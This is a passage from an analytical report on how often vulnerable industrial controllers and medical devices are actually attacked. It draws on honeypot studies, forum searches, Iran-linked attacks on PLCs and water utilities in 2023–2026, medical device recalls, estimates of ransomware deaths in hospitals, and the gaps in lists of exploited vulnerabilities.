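The data are incomplete because only about 30% of the Siemens devices gave a usable serial number, compared with 80% of the Allen-Bradley ones. The scans also covered only the standard ports, so they may have missed up to half of all exposed devices. The researchers had no reason to think that the missing devices were any more secure. A lack of opportunity can't explain the lack of attacks, because an attacker could have spent a year studying one of these controllers and another year writing an exploit, and in most cases would still have found it at the same address,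 running the same firmware.

### Searching for the attackers

The first search used the decoy network that recorded nine malicious uses of industrial protocols in 80,000 interactions. *Using Global Honeypot Networks to Detect Targeted ICS Attacks* (Dodson, Vingaard and Beresford, 2020) describes the network. The Danish company SecuriOT ran 120 decoys in 22 countries from March 2018 to April 2019. The decoys passed visitors' traffic on to real industrial equipment, so an attacker could do anything they could do to a working plant's controller. Simpler decoys imitate little more than a login screen.

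Most of the interactions were harmless. Known research scanners accounted for 70% of those over Modbus and 85% of those over the main protocol used in buildings. In eight of the nine attacks, the attacker tried to stop a device from working or communicating, and in the other they replayed commands to it. The attackers were skilled. Four of the attacks used methods that were unknown to the manufacturers and absent from public databases, and a fifth was the first known real use of a method that researchers had demonstrated earlier.

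The nine attacks may have come from fewer than nine attackers. Four came from a single network in Vietnam on two consecutive days, so there were probably at most six separate episodes.

The one-in-9,000 figure, however, understates the danger to each decoy. The 120 decoys ran for 13 months, a combined 130 years of exposure. Nine attacks in that time is about 7% per decoy per year, or one attack every 14 years for each decoy. At the same rate, 100,000 real devices would have faced about 7,000 attacks a year, and nobody has reported anything close to that. Either the decoys were unusually attractive to attackers or most attacks on real devices went unnoticed.

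Dodson and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. They suspect that the attackers were testing a method on a random machine or had mistaken a decoy for the specific plant they were after. In either case, the number of attacks on decoys would be a poor guide to the number on real devices. The 7% still shows that the same nine events can look negligible or fairly serious, depending on whether we divide by contacts or by years of exposure.

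Earlier decoy studies had recorded no such attacks, but they were less likely to see any. Many used simple decoys, ran for only weeks or months, or placed decoys on cloud servers, where nobody would install a real controller. Several also put most of their decoys in the United States, and only one of the nine attacks hit an American decoy.

For short periods in April and July 2018, SecuriOT also set up its decoys to look like vulnerable routers. Dodson and colleagues report that these decoys drew 222 malicious interactions on just 15 days, largely from a variant of Mirai. The decoys could therefore attract criminals when they offered something criminals wanted.

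A later experiment points to the same conclusion. In 2024, Censys and the monitoring company GreyNoise set up decoys of human-machine interfaces, the screens that staff use to watch and control a plant. Visitors mostly tried ordinary remote-access services, such as screen-sharing software, rather than the industrial protocols. An intruder who gets in that way may be able to use the same controls as the operator without knowing anything about PLCs. Decoys that record only industrial protocol traffic would miss these attempts.

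For the second search, Dodson and colleagues searched more than 70 million cybercrime forum posts, covering over ten years, for terms such as the names of manufacturers and protocols. They found 13,000 matching posts, but most were irrelevant. The term "ics", for example, matched 286 posts about Android Ice Cream Sandwich. After the team removed these, copied news stories and obvious boasting, fewer than 30 relevant threads remained. Some contained tutorials, lists of exposed devices or videos of people playing with somebody else's thermostat. Someone who claimed to work for a power company offered physical access to smart meters, but the researchers saw no sign that anyone accepted. In two threads, managers of industrial equipment described their security arrangements while complaining about their system administrators.

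The forums are informative because, on other subjects, criminal activity tends to rise when forum discussion of it does. For instance, a surge in posts about the cryptocurrency Monero came with a surge in malware that mined it on other people's computers. The search's main weakness is that the team read only posts in English. The term "ics" alone turned up 165 posts in Russian, which the team judged not worth translating after reading the English ones.

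The third search looked for industrial devices that Mirai had already infected. Mirai scans for new victims in a distinctive way, which revealed about 150,000 infected addresses a day. The researchers contacted these addresses using industrial protocols, and fewer than 1% gave a valid reply. Even those replies probably came from uninfected controllers that shared an address with an infected router, since none of the infected machines was scanning for industrial devices.

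This is the weakest of the three results. All known versions of Mirai attack devices that run Linux, and few industrial devices did, so the researchers had little reason to expect to find Mirai on them. Still, the result shows that nobody had adapted the most widely copied malware of the period to industrial equipment, at least not in a form that scans like the original.

Three quite different searches all failed to find large-scale criminal interest, which is good evidence against it. Dodson and colleagues explain the lack of interest mainly by high costs and uncertain profits. But a government agency doesn't need to profit from an attack, and it doesn't ask for help on a public forum. The study also excluded the famous attacks on industrial systems, such as Stuxnet, because they targeted particular organisations and reached unexposed controllers through Windows computers. Its results provide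 a base rate for opportunistic crime but are much weaker evidence about what a state might do.

### The quiet ends for some devices

The exception began in November 2023, when a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, started attacking controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. It got in with default passwords, according to Umbelino, and compromised at least 75 devices. The attackers replaced the controllers' programs with their own, and the FBI and CISA report that this malicious code was still turning up in July 2026.

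The 75 attacked devices were about 0.2% of the roughly 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, but a much larger share of the exposed Unitronics controllers, so the general rate understated the risk to those controllers' owners. Some owners also kept their controllers online after the attacks. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* reports that the number of exposed Unitronics devices fell by only 2.8% between June 2025 and March 2026. Many owners may have disconnected theirs earlier, but most of those who hadn't done so by June 2025 left them exposed.

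On 29 December 2025, attackers hit about 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland, according to the national response team, CERT Polska. They damaged control and communications equipment at the farms, which kept producing electricity but lost their remote connection to the grid operator. The attackers got in through exposed firewalls and remote-access equipment, and some of the devices behind these still had default passwords. Most counts of exposed industrial devices would leave out controllers behind such equipment, so a site can be open to attack even if none of its controllers shows up on Shodan or Censys.

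The Iranian-affiliated campaign of 2026 was broader than the one against Unitronics. Attackers had been disrupting American PLCs in local government, water and energy since at least March. When the FBI and CISA first described the campaign on 7 April, they had confirmed attacks only on Rockwell controllers and suspected that Siemens devices might be next. By 22 July, the agencies had also seen the attackers target Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers.

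The July version of the advisory also gives more detail about the damage. After connecting to a controller, the attackers copied its project file, which holds the program and settings for the process it runs. They then changed or deleted parts of the program and altered the data on operators' screens. At one American site, they loaded a modified project file that kept the normal program working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. A plant in that state might look normal to its staff until something went wrong. Modifying the file this way took more skill and patience than switching a controller off.

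Hackers have also targeted other systems that people had long worried about. According to Umbelino, Jordan's cybersecurity centre said in March 2026 that it had stopped an Iran-attributed attack on the country's wheat silos, in which the attackers tried to change the temperature and spoil the reserve. In May, news reports said that US officials suspected Iran-linked hackers of breaking into systems that monitor fuel tanks at petrol stations. Bitsight had earlier found thousands of these monitoring systems online, and the vast majority required no login.

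### Attacks without a numbered flaw

In the spring campaign, the attackers used the manufacturers' own software on rented servers to connect, so their commands looked like those of ordinary engineers. The FBI and CISA say their advisory is "not highlighting a new vulnerability" and describe the targeting as opportunistic.

In April, the FBI and CISA referred owners to Rockwell's guidance on CVE-2021-22681, a flaw from 2021 that lets an attacker bypass authentication on some Rockwell controllers. But they mentioned it only as further reading, and their account of how the attackers got in doesn't include it. From what they have published, we can't rule out that the flaw helped in some cases, but it wasn't necessary for the campaign as a whole, which also covered controllers from two other manufacturers.

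The Unitronics attacks eventually appeared in the statistics for numbered flaws because the default password received its own CVE number, CVE-2023-6448, in December 2023. CISA then added it to its KEV list, where the compromise of at least 75 devices counts as one entry. The share of exploited Unitronics flaws, if calculated a month earlier, would have missed the campaign, though it was already under way.

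The campaign also shows that the variety of industrial equipment gives it only limited protection. Attackers who use the manufacturers' own software don't have to write an exploit for each model. They do have to learn a different program for each make, but these attackers seem to have done that for three makes within about five months.

### Why the attacks increased

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had expected something like the escalation that the FBI and CISA attributed to the hostilities with Iran. In early March 2026, it urged water utilities to be more vigilant. It based the warning on events in the Middle East and on past break-ins by Iranian groups to exposed equipment at water systems, rather than on any new flaw.

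The hostilities are a good explanation because the obvious change was in the attackers' motive. The number of exposed devices had barely changed, many of the controllers had been open for years, and the method needed no technical discovery.

However, the attackers seem to have started preparing long before March 2026. The FBI and CISA list internet addresses that the group used to communicate with American controllers, and it had been using several of them since January 2025. The agencies don't say what the group was doing then. It may have been collecting information about devices that it only later decided to disrupt. If so, the hostilities explain when the group did damage better than why it was interested in the devices, and it spent some of the earlier quiet period preparing.

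### The water attacks of July 2026

The FBI and EPA warned on 30 July that water utilities in at least seven states had reported a new wave of incidents since 27 July. The attackers targeted Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers. The 1400 is the model whose 2018 flaw had attracted little attention, but the attackers didn't need that flaw. They reached controllers that were open to the internet, changed the controllers' addresses and set new passwords, which left the utilities unable to see or control their own equipment. Cheek concludes that there was "no software vulnerability to patch".

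A utility would have been left vulnerable if it had relied on the flaw's low EPSS score, or if it had installed the update but kept the controller online.

Minnesota was hit particularly hard, with attacks on more than 30 community water systems. In the city of Braham, Cheek reports, the attackers disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant. In Plymouth, two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations lost their cellular connections. Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, but an official said all were operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* notes that reports had come from 12 states by late August.

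CISA (2026) reported on 30 July that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water and others had to run their systems by hand for a sustained period. Officials nevertheless had no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

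CISA saw attacks on water organisations large and small. Good security practices didn't always protect them, because contractors or equipment suppliers had sometimes installed cellular modems that weren't in the utility's records. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the affected controllers were connected directly to such a modem with no firewall. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar networks that outside firms had set up for them. An attacker who has found a way into one customer's system may be able to get into many others with little extra work. Attacks therefore come in clusters, and a utility has much more reason to worry if another customer of its contractor has been hit.

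Responsibility for this wave is less clear than for the spring campaign. The FBI and EPA referred only to "malicious cyber actors". CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported that the authorities were looking into an Iranian role, and on 20 August *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the attacks as the suspected work of Iran-linked groups. The timing and targets fit that suspicion. But locking operators out is a cruder technique than quietly rewriting a safety program, and other attackers could have copied the idea after the agencies publicly described the spring campaign. A forecaster should treat the link between the July wave and the hostilities as likely but not established.

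### From counts to rates

CISA's count of more than 100 targeted water systems in July can be divided by several different totals. The table uses 100 for simplicity.

| Comparison group | Size | Share targeted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed industrial hosts worldwide (Censys) | 134,000 | 0.07% |
| Exposed industrial hosts in the United States (Censys) | about 43,000 | 0.2% |
| Exposed Rockwell installations in the United States (Cheek) | 1,600 to 2,100 | 5% to 6% |
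| Exposed MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 installations in the United States (Cheek) | about 650 | 15% |

The bottom two rows are upper estimates in that they assume every targeted system used the equipment in question. CISA's figure covers the whole month and all makes, while the wave against the MicroLogix began only on the 27th. But the rates may be too low for water utilities, because many of the Rockwell installations belong to other kinds of owners. Cheek's counts come from the weeks around the attacks, when some victims may already have dropped off the internet because the attackers had changed their addresses or the owners had disconnected them.

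CISA counted systems that attackers had targeted, not systems they had broken into. SecureWorld notes that this was the first figure a federal agency had given for the wave of attacks, so there are no official counts for earlier months to compare it with. The nearest comparison is the Unitronics campaign, whose known total of 75 devices is smaller than CISA's count for this one month.

Multiplying these percentages by twelve would not give a reliable yearly rate, because July was exceptional. For most exposed devices worldwide, including nearly all building controllers, the evidence still suggests a very low rate of attack. An American water utility with a MicroLogix on a cellular modem probably had a chance of being attacked that month of between a few per cent and the 15% in the table. Before then, attackers had apparently shown no interest in the controller's best-known flaw for more than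 eight years.

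## Have vulnerable medical devices been attacked?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has warned about their security flaws since 2013. According to *Cybersecurity*, the FDA page that lists these warnings, the agency knows of no injuries or deaths from attacks on any of the devices they cover. But malware that wasn't aimed at medical devices has infected them, and attacks on hospitals' ordinary computers have disrupted care on a large scale and probably killed patients.

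### What researchers have demonstrated

In 2011 a researcher showed at the Black Hat security conference that an attacker could hack a wireless insulin pump in a way that might kill the wearer, according to TechTarget's *Why medical device vulnerabilities are hard to prioritize*. A team at the security company McAfee later found flaws in a B. Braun infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs or fluids into a patient's body. The flaws would let an attacker change the dose, and staff could notice only after the patient had received a significant amount of the drug. B. Braun closed the main route of attack in its latest version, but hospitals still use older pumps. In 2015 the manufacturer Hospira confirmed that an outsider could get into its Symbiq infusion pumps through a hospital's network.

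These demonstrations show that the flaws exist and that someone can write a working exploit. Reaching the device is harder. The attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers work by radio, so the attacker has to be near the patient, and an infusion pump is normally on a hospital's internal network. These devices are much less exposed than an industrial controller on a cellular modem.

However, hospital networks are not always well separated from the outside. The *State of CPS Security Report* (2023) by Claroty, which sells security for such equipment, found that 22% of the hospitals in its data had devices connecting the guest network to the internal one. About 4% of surgical devices communicated on a guest network, where a visitor might be able to reach them.

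### Pacemakers, insulin pumps and patient monitors

The 2017 pacemaker recall addressed flaws in devices made by St. Jude Medical, which is now part of Abbott. The security company MedSec found the flaws, and Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when a company's share price falls, published them in 2016 (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). At least one party could therefore make money from the flaws without attacking a patient.

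CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reported that an attacker with commercially available equipment could have drained the battery of an Abbott pacemaker or made it pace the heart wrongly. The recall to fix this covered about 465,000 implanted devices in the United States and consisted of a software update. American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the update took about three minutes at a clinic and that there were no known cases of harm. It also reported that the FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

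Medtronic couldn't update many of its older MiniMed insulin pumps, so in June 2019 it began replacing them. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that someone nearby could connect to a pump wirelessly and make it deliver too much insulin or none, either of which could be life-threatening. The FDA was not aware of any reports of harm. About 4,000 Americans were using the pumps, according to RAPS, a regulatory professional society.

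That November, the FDA classified a related recall of MiniMed remote controls as Class I, its most serious category, which covers products that may cause serious injury or death. MedTech Dive (2019) reported that the agency still knew of no harm. A Class I rating, like a critical CVSS score, doesn't require that anyone has attempted an attack.

In January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about a patient monitor from the Chinese company Contec, which displays vital signs. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* gives the monitor's worst flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. An attacker could take over every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. The software also contains a backdoor, a hidden function that could let outsiders replace files on the device. CISA had received no reports of public exploitation targeting these flaws, and the FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths,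 according to its *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). Contec's fix, released by July 2025, removes the monitor's networking, so staff have to be in the room to read it.

By default, the Contec monitor sends unencrypted patient data to a fixed internet address whenever staff connect a patient to it. A hospital that had the monitor online may have been leaking medical information for years without anyone exploiting a flaw. That leak wouldn't count as exploitation in the wild, although the data might reach the same people as it would after an attack.

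Recalls for security flaws continued in 2026. GE HealthCare recalled 24 CT scanners in the United States because of a flaw in how a connected server checks users' identities (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). Some versions of the company's image-viewing software could expose login details (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). Edan Diagnostics recalled a vital signs monitor after the FDA wrote to it about possible security issues (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-1143-2026*). A recall of IntelePACS, which hospitals use to manage medical images, followed in November. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, alter or delete patients' images, and lock out staff (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*).

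All four recalls are in Class II, the middle category, and in each case the stated reason was a flaw rather than an attack.

### What "not purposely targeted" leaves out

The FDA's page lists 18 alerts from June 2013 to January 2025. For all of them, the agency says it is not aware that devices or systems in clinical use "have been purposely targeted". This does not rule out untargeted infections. The 2013 notice followed incidents in which malware had infected or disabled networked medical devices, according to a copy of the announcement on beSpacific. HealthExec's *FDA issues warning on cybersecurity of medical devices* confirms that the agency knew of no injuries and no deliberate targeting in those incidents. The introduction to guidance from FDA (2026) says that cybersecurity incidents have made medical devices inoperable.

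Malware has infected medical devices in hospitals and stopped some of them from working. The FDA says only that it doesn't know of anyone who set out to attack these devices.

Some security companies dispute even that. TrapX, which sold decoy systems to hospitals, described an attack that could compromise X-ray machines, blood gas analysers and CT scanners. TechTarget reports that TrapX researchers said in 2017 that attackers were using medical devices to get into hospital networks, not to kill anyone. In November 2022 another company, Armis, warned of malware on infusion pumps in active use. Both companies have an interest in making hospitals worry, but their claims are plausible, because an old computer that can't run antivirus software is a good place for an intruder to hide. If TrapX is right, attackers have deliberately targeted devices in clinical use.

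The most dramatic evidence that vulnerable medical devices have been attacked is a survey the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, published in May 2017. SecurityWeek's *A Fact Check on Medical Device Security* reports that 38% of respondents from healthcare providers said they knew of a patient who had received inappropriate treatment because of an insecure device. Among respondents from device makers, 39% confirmed that attackers had taken control of medical devices.

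These figures are weak evidence of attacks on patients. They are shares of respondents, not of devices or hospitals, and several respondents may have known about the same incident. Some could also have answered yes after reading about a case elsewhere, and an insecure device can deliver the wrong treatment because of an accidental malware infection or a malfunction. The survey's sponsor, Synopsys, sells software security services and employed the author of the SecurityWeek article. Still, if even a few respondents were describing incidents in their own hospitals, the FDA hasn't heard about every incident.

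### Surveys of vulnerable devices

The largest survey of a single type of device is a 2022 analysis by Palo Alto Networks of more than 200,000 infusion pumps from seven manufacturers. It found that 75% of the pumps had at least one of about 40 known vulnerabilities or had set off at least one of about 70 types of security alert. Factory-set passwords and unusual network traffic can both trigger alerts, so the share of pumps with a known vulnerability could be lower than 75%. All the pumps were on the networks of Palo Alto Networks customers, who may not be typical.

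More than 100,000 of the pumps (52%) were susceptible to two flaws published in 2019, one with a CVSS score of 9.8. Both are in IPnet, a networking component that many medical and industrial products use. The FDA had received no reports of harm from the IPnet flaws when it issued an alert about them in October 2019, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA alerts providers, others to medical device cyber vulnerability* (2019). Two other flaws, each present in about half of the pumps, are useful only to someone with physical access to the pump.

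The FBI's *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022) cites a similar figure from a security company, which found that 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. The FBI warns that attackers could make devices give false readings or overdoses, but it doesn't name a case of anyone doing so.

The FBI cites an average of 6.2 flaws per medical device, while Joshua Corman of Claroty told TechTarget that the average device has more than 1,000, most of which are not exploitable. The FBI's figure probably covers flaws that companies have announced for the device itself, and Corman's also includes flaws in its operating system and other software.

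Healthcare organisations share information about threats through Health-ISAC, whose *2023 State of Cybersecurity for Medical Devices and Healthcare Systems* (2023) found 993 flaws in 966 products from 117 vendors. The report calls 160 of the flaws (16%) "weaponized", meaning that a working demonstration of an attack exists, whether or not attackers have used it. Only seven of the flaws (0.7%) had been used by hacking groups of the kind that governments often support, and four (0.4%) were associated with ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment.

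Most of the 993 vulnerabilities were in healthcare software such as patient record systems. Infusion pumps had 58, and pacemakers and implanted defibrillators had two. The low number for implants may only mean that few researchers have examined them, since doing so takes special equipment and access to the devices.

### Flaws that attackers exploited somewhere else

All seven flaws that Health-ISAC links to state-backed groups are in general-purpose software. Four are in jQuery, a widely used library of code for web pages, two are in Log4j, which programs use to keep logs, and one is in the Windows printing service. Attackers have good reason to use such flaws against ordinary computers, and the report doesn't identify a medical device that these groups attacked with them. It also says that three ransomware groups exploit the printing flaw, which affects a navigation system for surgeons.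 An attack could therefore interrupt an operation, but the report's findings don't show that this has happened.

People can misread a statement such as "93% of healthcare organisations have known exploited vulnerabilities in their devices" in the same way. "Known exploited" means that attackers have used the flaw somewhere in the world. If criminals use a Windows flaw against a law firm, CISA may add it to its KEV list. Every unpatched hospital scanner that runs the same version of Windows then has a known exploited vulnerability, even if no attacker has ever contacted it.

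Claroty's data fit this explanation. In 2023, 23% of the medical devices it analysed had at least one flaw on the CISA KEV list. The share was 72% for imaging devices, many of which run on old versions of Windows, but 9% for surgical devices. Claroty also reports that an operating system update or another patch from the software's vendor can fix more than nine in ten of the critical flaws on the list. These fixes may take months to reach a medical device because the device's manufacturer has to certify them first.

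Counting organisations instead of devices also makes the problem look more widespread. If each device independently had a 23% chance of having a known exploited vulnerability, an organisation with ten devices would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.77^10) of having at least one. A large hospital can have thousands of infusion pumps alone, so nearly every hospital will have such a vulnerability somewhere, whether or not attackers are interested in medical devices.

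EPSS scores have the same limitation, since they forecast attempts against any machine with the flaw. Claroty found flaws with high scores in 11% of patient devices and 10% of surgical ones. It mistakenly interprets a high score as a sign that someone will discover a vulnerability in the device, when the scored flaws are already public.

No study seems to have checked every CVE number in CISA's medical advisories against EPSS and the KEV lists, which would help measure how often attackers use medical flaws in particular. The closest is a review by the security company Trellix of 270 flaws specific to medical devices and software, published between 2019 and 2022. TechTarget reports that about 30% of them could let an attacker run code remotely, but Trellix judged exploitation "not likely", which is an expert opinion rather than a measured rate. A forecaster who needs a number has to start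 from the rates for software in general, which rely on sensors that are poorly placed to detect attacks inside hospitals.

### How the harm has arrived

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries. It spread by itself through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, attacking any vulnerable machine it could reach. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst affected organisations. Some hospitals had to divert patients, and staff treated others without access to their online records. The NHS cancelled thousands of appointments and operations, and its response initially cost an estimated £92 million, according to TechTarget.

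WannaCry infected MRI scanners and other diagnostic equipment that ran Windows. It used a flaw in Windows, so the attackers did not have to find a flaw in the scanners or even know the scanners were there. A count of exploited flaws in medical devices would therefore not include the flaw WannaCry used.

Since then, ransomware gangs have deliberately attacked many hospitals, usually through their ordinary computer systems. These attacks are profitable enough that criminals have had little need to attack devices. The FBI received 210 reports of ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in 2022, according to Claroty. In one attack in 2020, criminals compromised more than 5,000 computers and 1,300 servers at an American health network, which went more than a month without critical imaging services. Attacks on ordinary computers can limit the use of even a working scanner by preventing doctors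 from opening its images.

Cyberattacks on device makers can also disrupt care. Stryker, Boston Scientific, Medtronic and Abbott disclosed cyberattacks in 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Handala, a hacking group widely linked to Iran, claimed the March attack on Stryker, which Digital Health Insights treats as an example of disruption as a goal in itself. Stryker said its products remained safe to use, but its *A Message To Our Customers* (2026) acknowledges that shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations involving personalised implants.

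According to RTTNews, Maryland's emergency medical agency told hospitals that Lifenet, which sends heart readings from ambulances, was largely not working in parts of the state. The agency advised paramedics to relay the information by radio. This doesn't necessarily contradict Stryker's statement, since a device can be safe while the service it depends on is down.

### Deaths from hospital ransomware

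It's hard to tell how many people ransomware has killed, because a patient who dies during an outage might have died anyway. Health-ISAC describes the death of an infant after an attack on a medical centre, where a network outage had cut staff off from fetal heartbeat monitors. The attackers didn't need to tamper with the monitors. We can't tell from a single case how likely the child would have been to survive with a working network.

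The best-known estimate of total deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay. They matched a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, which made sense because an attack changes who gets admitted afterwards, for example when a hospital turns ambulances away. About three in 100 Medicare patients would normally die during a hospital stay, and the attacks raised that to about four. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

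The true total could well be higher. The estimate leaves out younger patients with other insurance and people who had to travel further because the nearest hospital was turning patients away. But it rests on a fairly small number of attacks, and because it is a statistical excess, nobody can say which patients would have lived without the attacks. Hospitals may also differ in how well they cope without computers, so the same increase may not apply to future attacks.

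Some of the harm falls on hospitals that weren't attacked. Claroty summarises a 2023 study from one of the American Medical Association's journals that compared emergency departments near an attacked hospital before, during and after the attack. During the attack, these departments had more patients, ambulance arrivals and stroke cases, and longer waits. The researchers concluded that such an attack "should be considered a regional disaster". They didn't measure deaths, but delays can be fatal for stroke patients.

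All of this is consistent with the FDA's statement about device flaws. It can be true both that the agency knows of no patient killed through a hacked pacemaker or infusion pump and that ransomware kills dozens of people in the hospitals that use these devices.

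## Does no reported exploitation mean no exploitation?

The FDA can learn of an attack on an insulin pump only if someone notices that something happened, recognises it as an attack and tells the agency. Every count of exploited flaws depends on the same steps. Opportunistic attacks and visible damage usually come to light, but a government's quiet intrusion can stay hidden for years. A low count is therefore better evidence that opportunistic or visibly damaging attacks are rare than that quiet government intrusions are.

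### How an attack gets onto a list

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a company's firewall. For the flaw to be listed as exploited, the firewall has to record the attack, or a nearby sensor has to capture the traffic. Someone then has to recognize the attack and identify the flaw it used, which is difficult if nobody has described the flaw yet. The victim or an investigator also has to share the finding. Dodson and colleagues note that industrial companies treat break-ins as commercially sensitive, so investigations rarely lead to public disclosure of the flaws involved. Finally, whoever keeps the list has to accept the evidence, and CISA won't list a flaw that has no CVE number or no remedy, however good the evidence is.

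Public disclosure can come months after exploitation begins. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which introduces the company's annual report, describes several investigations in which Dragos told manufacturers about flaws that attackers were already using. Dragos then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere.

The resulting lists differ greatly. VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real machines with vulnerable software. In the first half of 2026, they recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly classed as exploited. According to Garrity, only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. CISA had also not listed two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, although VulnCheck had seen attackers use them to steal login details and install cryptocurrency-mining software. But the decoys recorded no attacks on the other 434 flaws, so anyone who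 relied on the decoys alone would have missed about seven in eight.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) combines several lists of exploited flaws as they stood on 3 November 2026. Previdian's list had 3,302 entries, CISA's had 1,766, the list from Shadowserver's decoys had 1,283, and the EU cybersecurity agency's had 82. Together with other recorded sightings, the lists gave evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws. CISA's list therefore covered at most 47% of the flaws publicly reported as exploited.

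Most of these gaps aren't mistakes, because a government, a manufacturer and a monitoring company see different attacks. For this reason *GCVE* (2026), which describes a decentralised system for numbering flaws, treats each listing as a claim by one observer at one time. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires notification of actively exploited flaws, but *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) finds the definition loose and raises the question of whose evidence should count.

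Mell and Spring say that if a flaw is missing from a list of exploited vulnerabilities, its status is unknown. They call it a "KEV visibility error" when the flaw is missing because the list's owner hasn't heard about the exploitation. Their LEV metric gave several hundred flaws a probability of almost 1 of having been exploited, and many of those were not on the lists they checked. Nobody knows LEV's margin of error, so the missing flaws would need to be investigated before being counted as omissions. Martinuz and Ceravolo similarly warn that, in their test of EPSS, a flaw that CISA didn't list within 180 days may still have been exploited.

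### How few industrial networks anyone monitors

Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that fewer than 10% of the world's industrial networks have monitoring. The figure is an estimate from Dragos, which sells this kind of monitoring. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) gives it as the share of networks with "meaningful" monitoring and doesn't explain the method.

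Other figures are much higher. Dragos found adequate monitoring in 46% of its own assessments. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 49% of respondents had detection designed for industrial systems, although coverage was much lower at the levels closest to the machinery, according to a summary by Dragos (2025). But organisations that hire a security company or answer a security survey probably care more about security than most, so the 10% could still be about right worldwide, though it is an informed guess by an interested party.

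Many attacks go undetected even on monitored networks. Dragos runs penetration tests, in which a client pays to have its own network attacked. In 56% of these tests, the testers misused tools already on the client's computers without setting off an alert.

About 30% of Dragos's investigations in 2025 began because someone noticed that something seemed wrong with the plant, rather than because of an alert. In many of these cases, nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an attacker was responsible. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* notes that some of the anomalies could never be classified.

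An intrusion at an American utility in May 2025 shows how missing records can affect the statistics. Help Net Security reports that the attackers used two flaws in Ivanti software for managing mobile devices, stole login details and moved further into the network. Investigators had too few records from the neighbouring networks to tell whether the attackers had gone on towards the industrial systems. A database might record this as an intrusion with no industrial consequences, when it should list the consequences as unknown.

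Attacks can also go uncounted because companies mislabel them. Dragos counted about 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in 2025. It thinks the real number is far higher, because companies often record an attack as an ordinary IT incident if it hit a Windows computer, even though operators may have used that computer to run the plant.

### What decoys miss

Decoys are good at recording attackers who will attack any vulnerable machine. Dodson and colleagues explain that an attacker who already knows a particular plant's address can attack it without ever contacting a decoy. An attacker who has to search for the plant may contact a decoy along the way, then leave without attacking it. Only someone who doesn't much care which device they attack, or who mistakes the decoy for the real target, is likely to reveal their capabilities.

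Attackers can also find exposed equipment without scanning for it themselves. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, uses public search engines such as Shodan and Censys, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). A decoy would then log only a visit from a well-known research scanner, which the decoy's operators would count as harmless.

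Skilled attackers may also recognise a decoy. *ICSLure* (2025) reports that simple industrial decoys are easy to identify because they often can't respond like real devices, and cites an analysis of 30 designs that found none satisfactory for every purpose. More realistic decoys do better, and the SecuriOT decoy network caught four attack methods that were new to the manufacturers. Dodson and colleagues take this as proof that a large, realistic network can detect targeted attacks, and it can detect some of them. But they also say that targeted attackers look for specific devices and may take a long time to hit a decoy by accident, and an attacker who never hits one won't appear in the data.

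Dragos finds that attackers usually enter industrial networks through remote-access equipment, login systems or firewalls between the office and the plant, rather than through an exposed controller. Decoy controllers on the public internet can't record those intrusions.

### Access held in reserve

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that Volt Typhoon had broken into the IT networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The public first heard of the group in May 2023, so at least one of these break-ins had gone unreported for more than four years. A database entry by Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, still dates the campaign from mid-2021, more than two years after the earliest of these break-ins.

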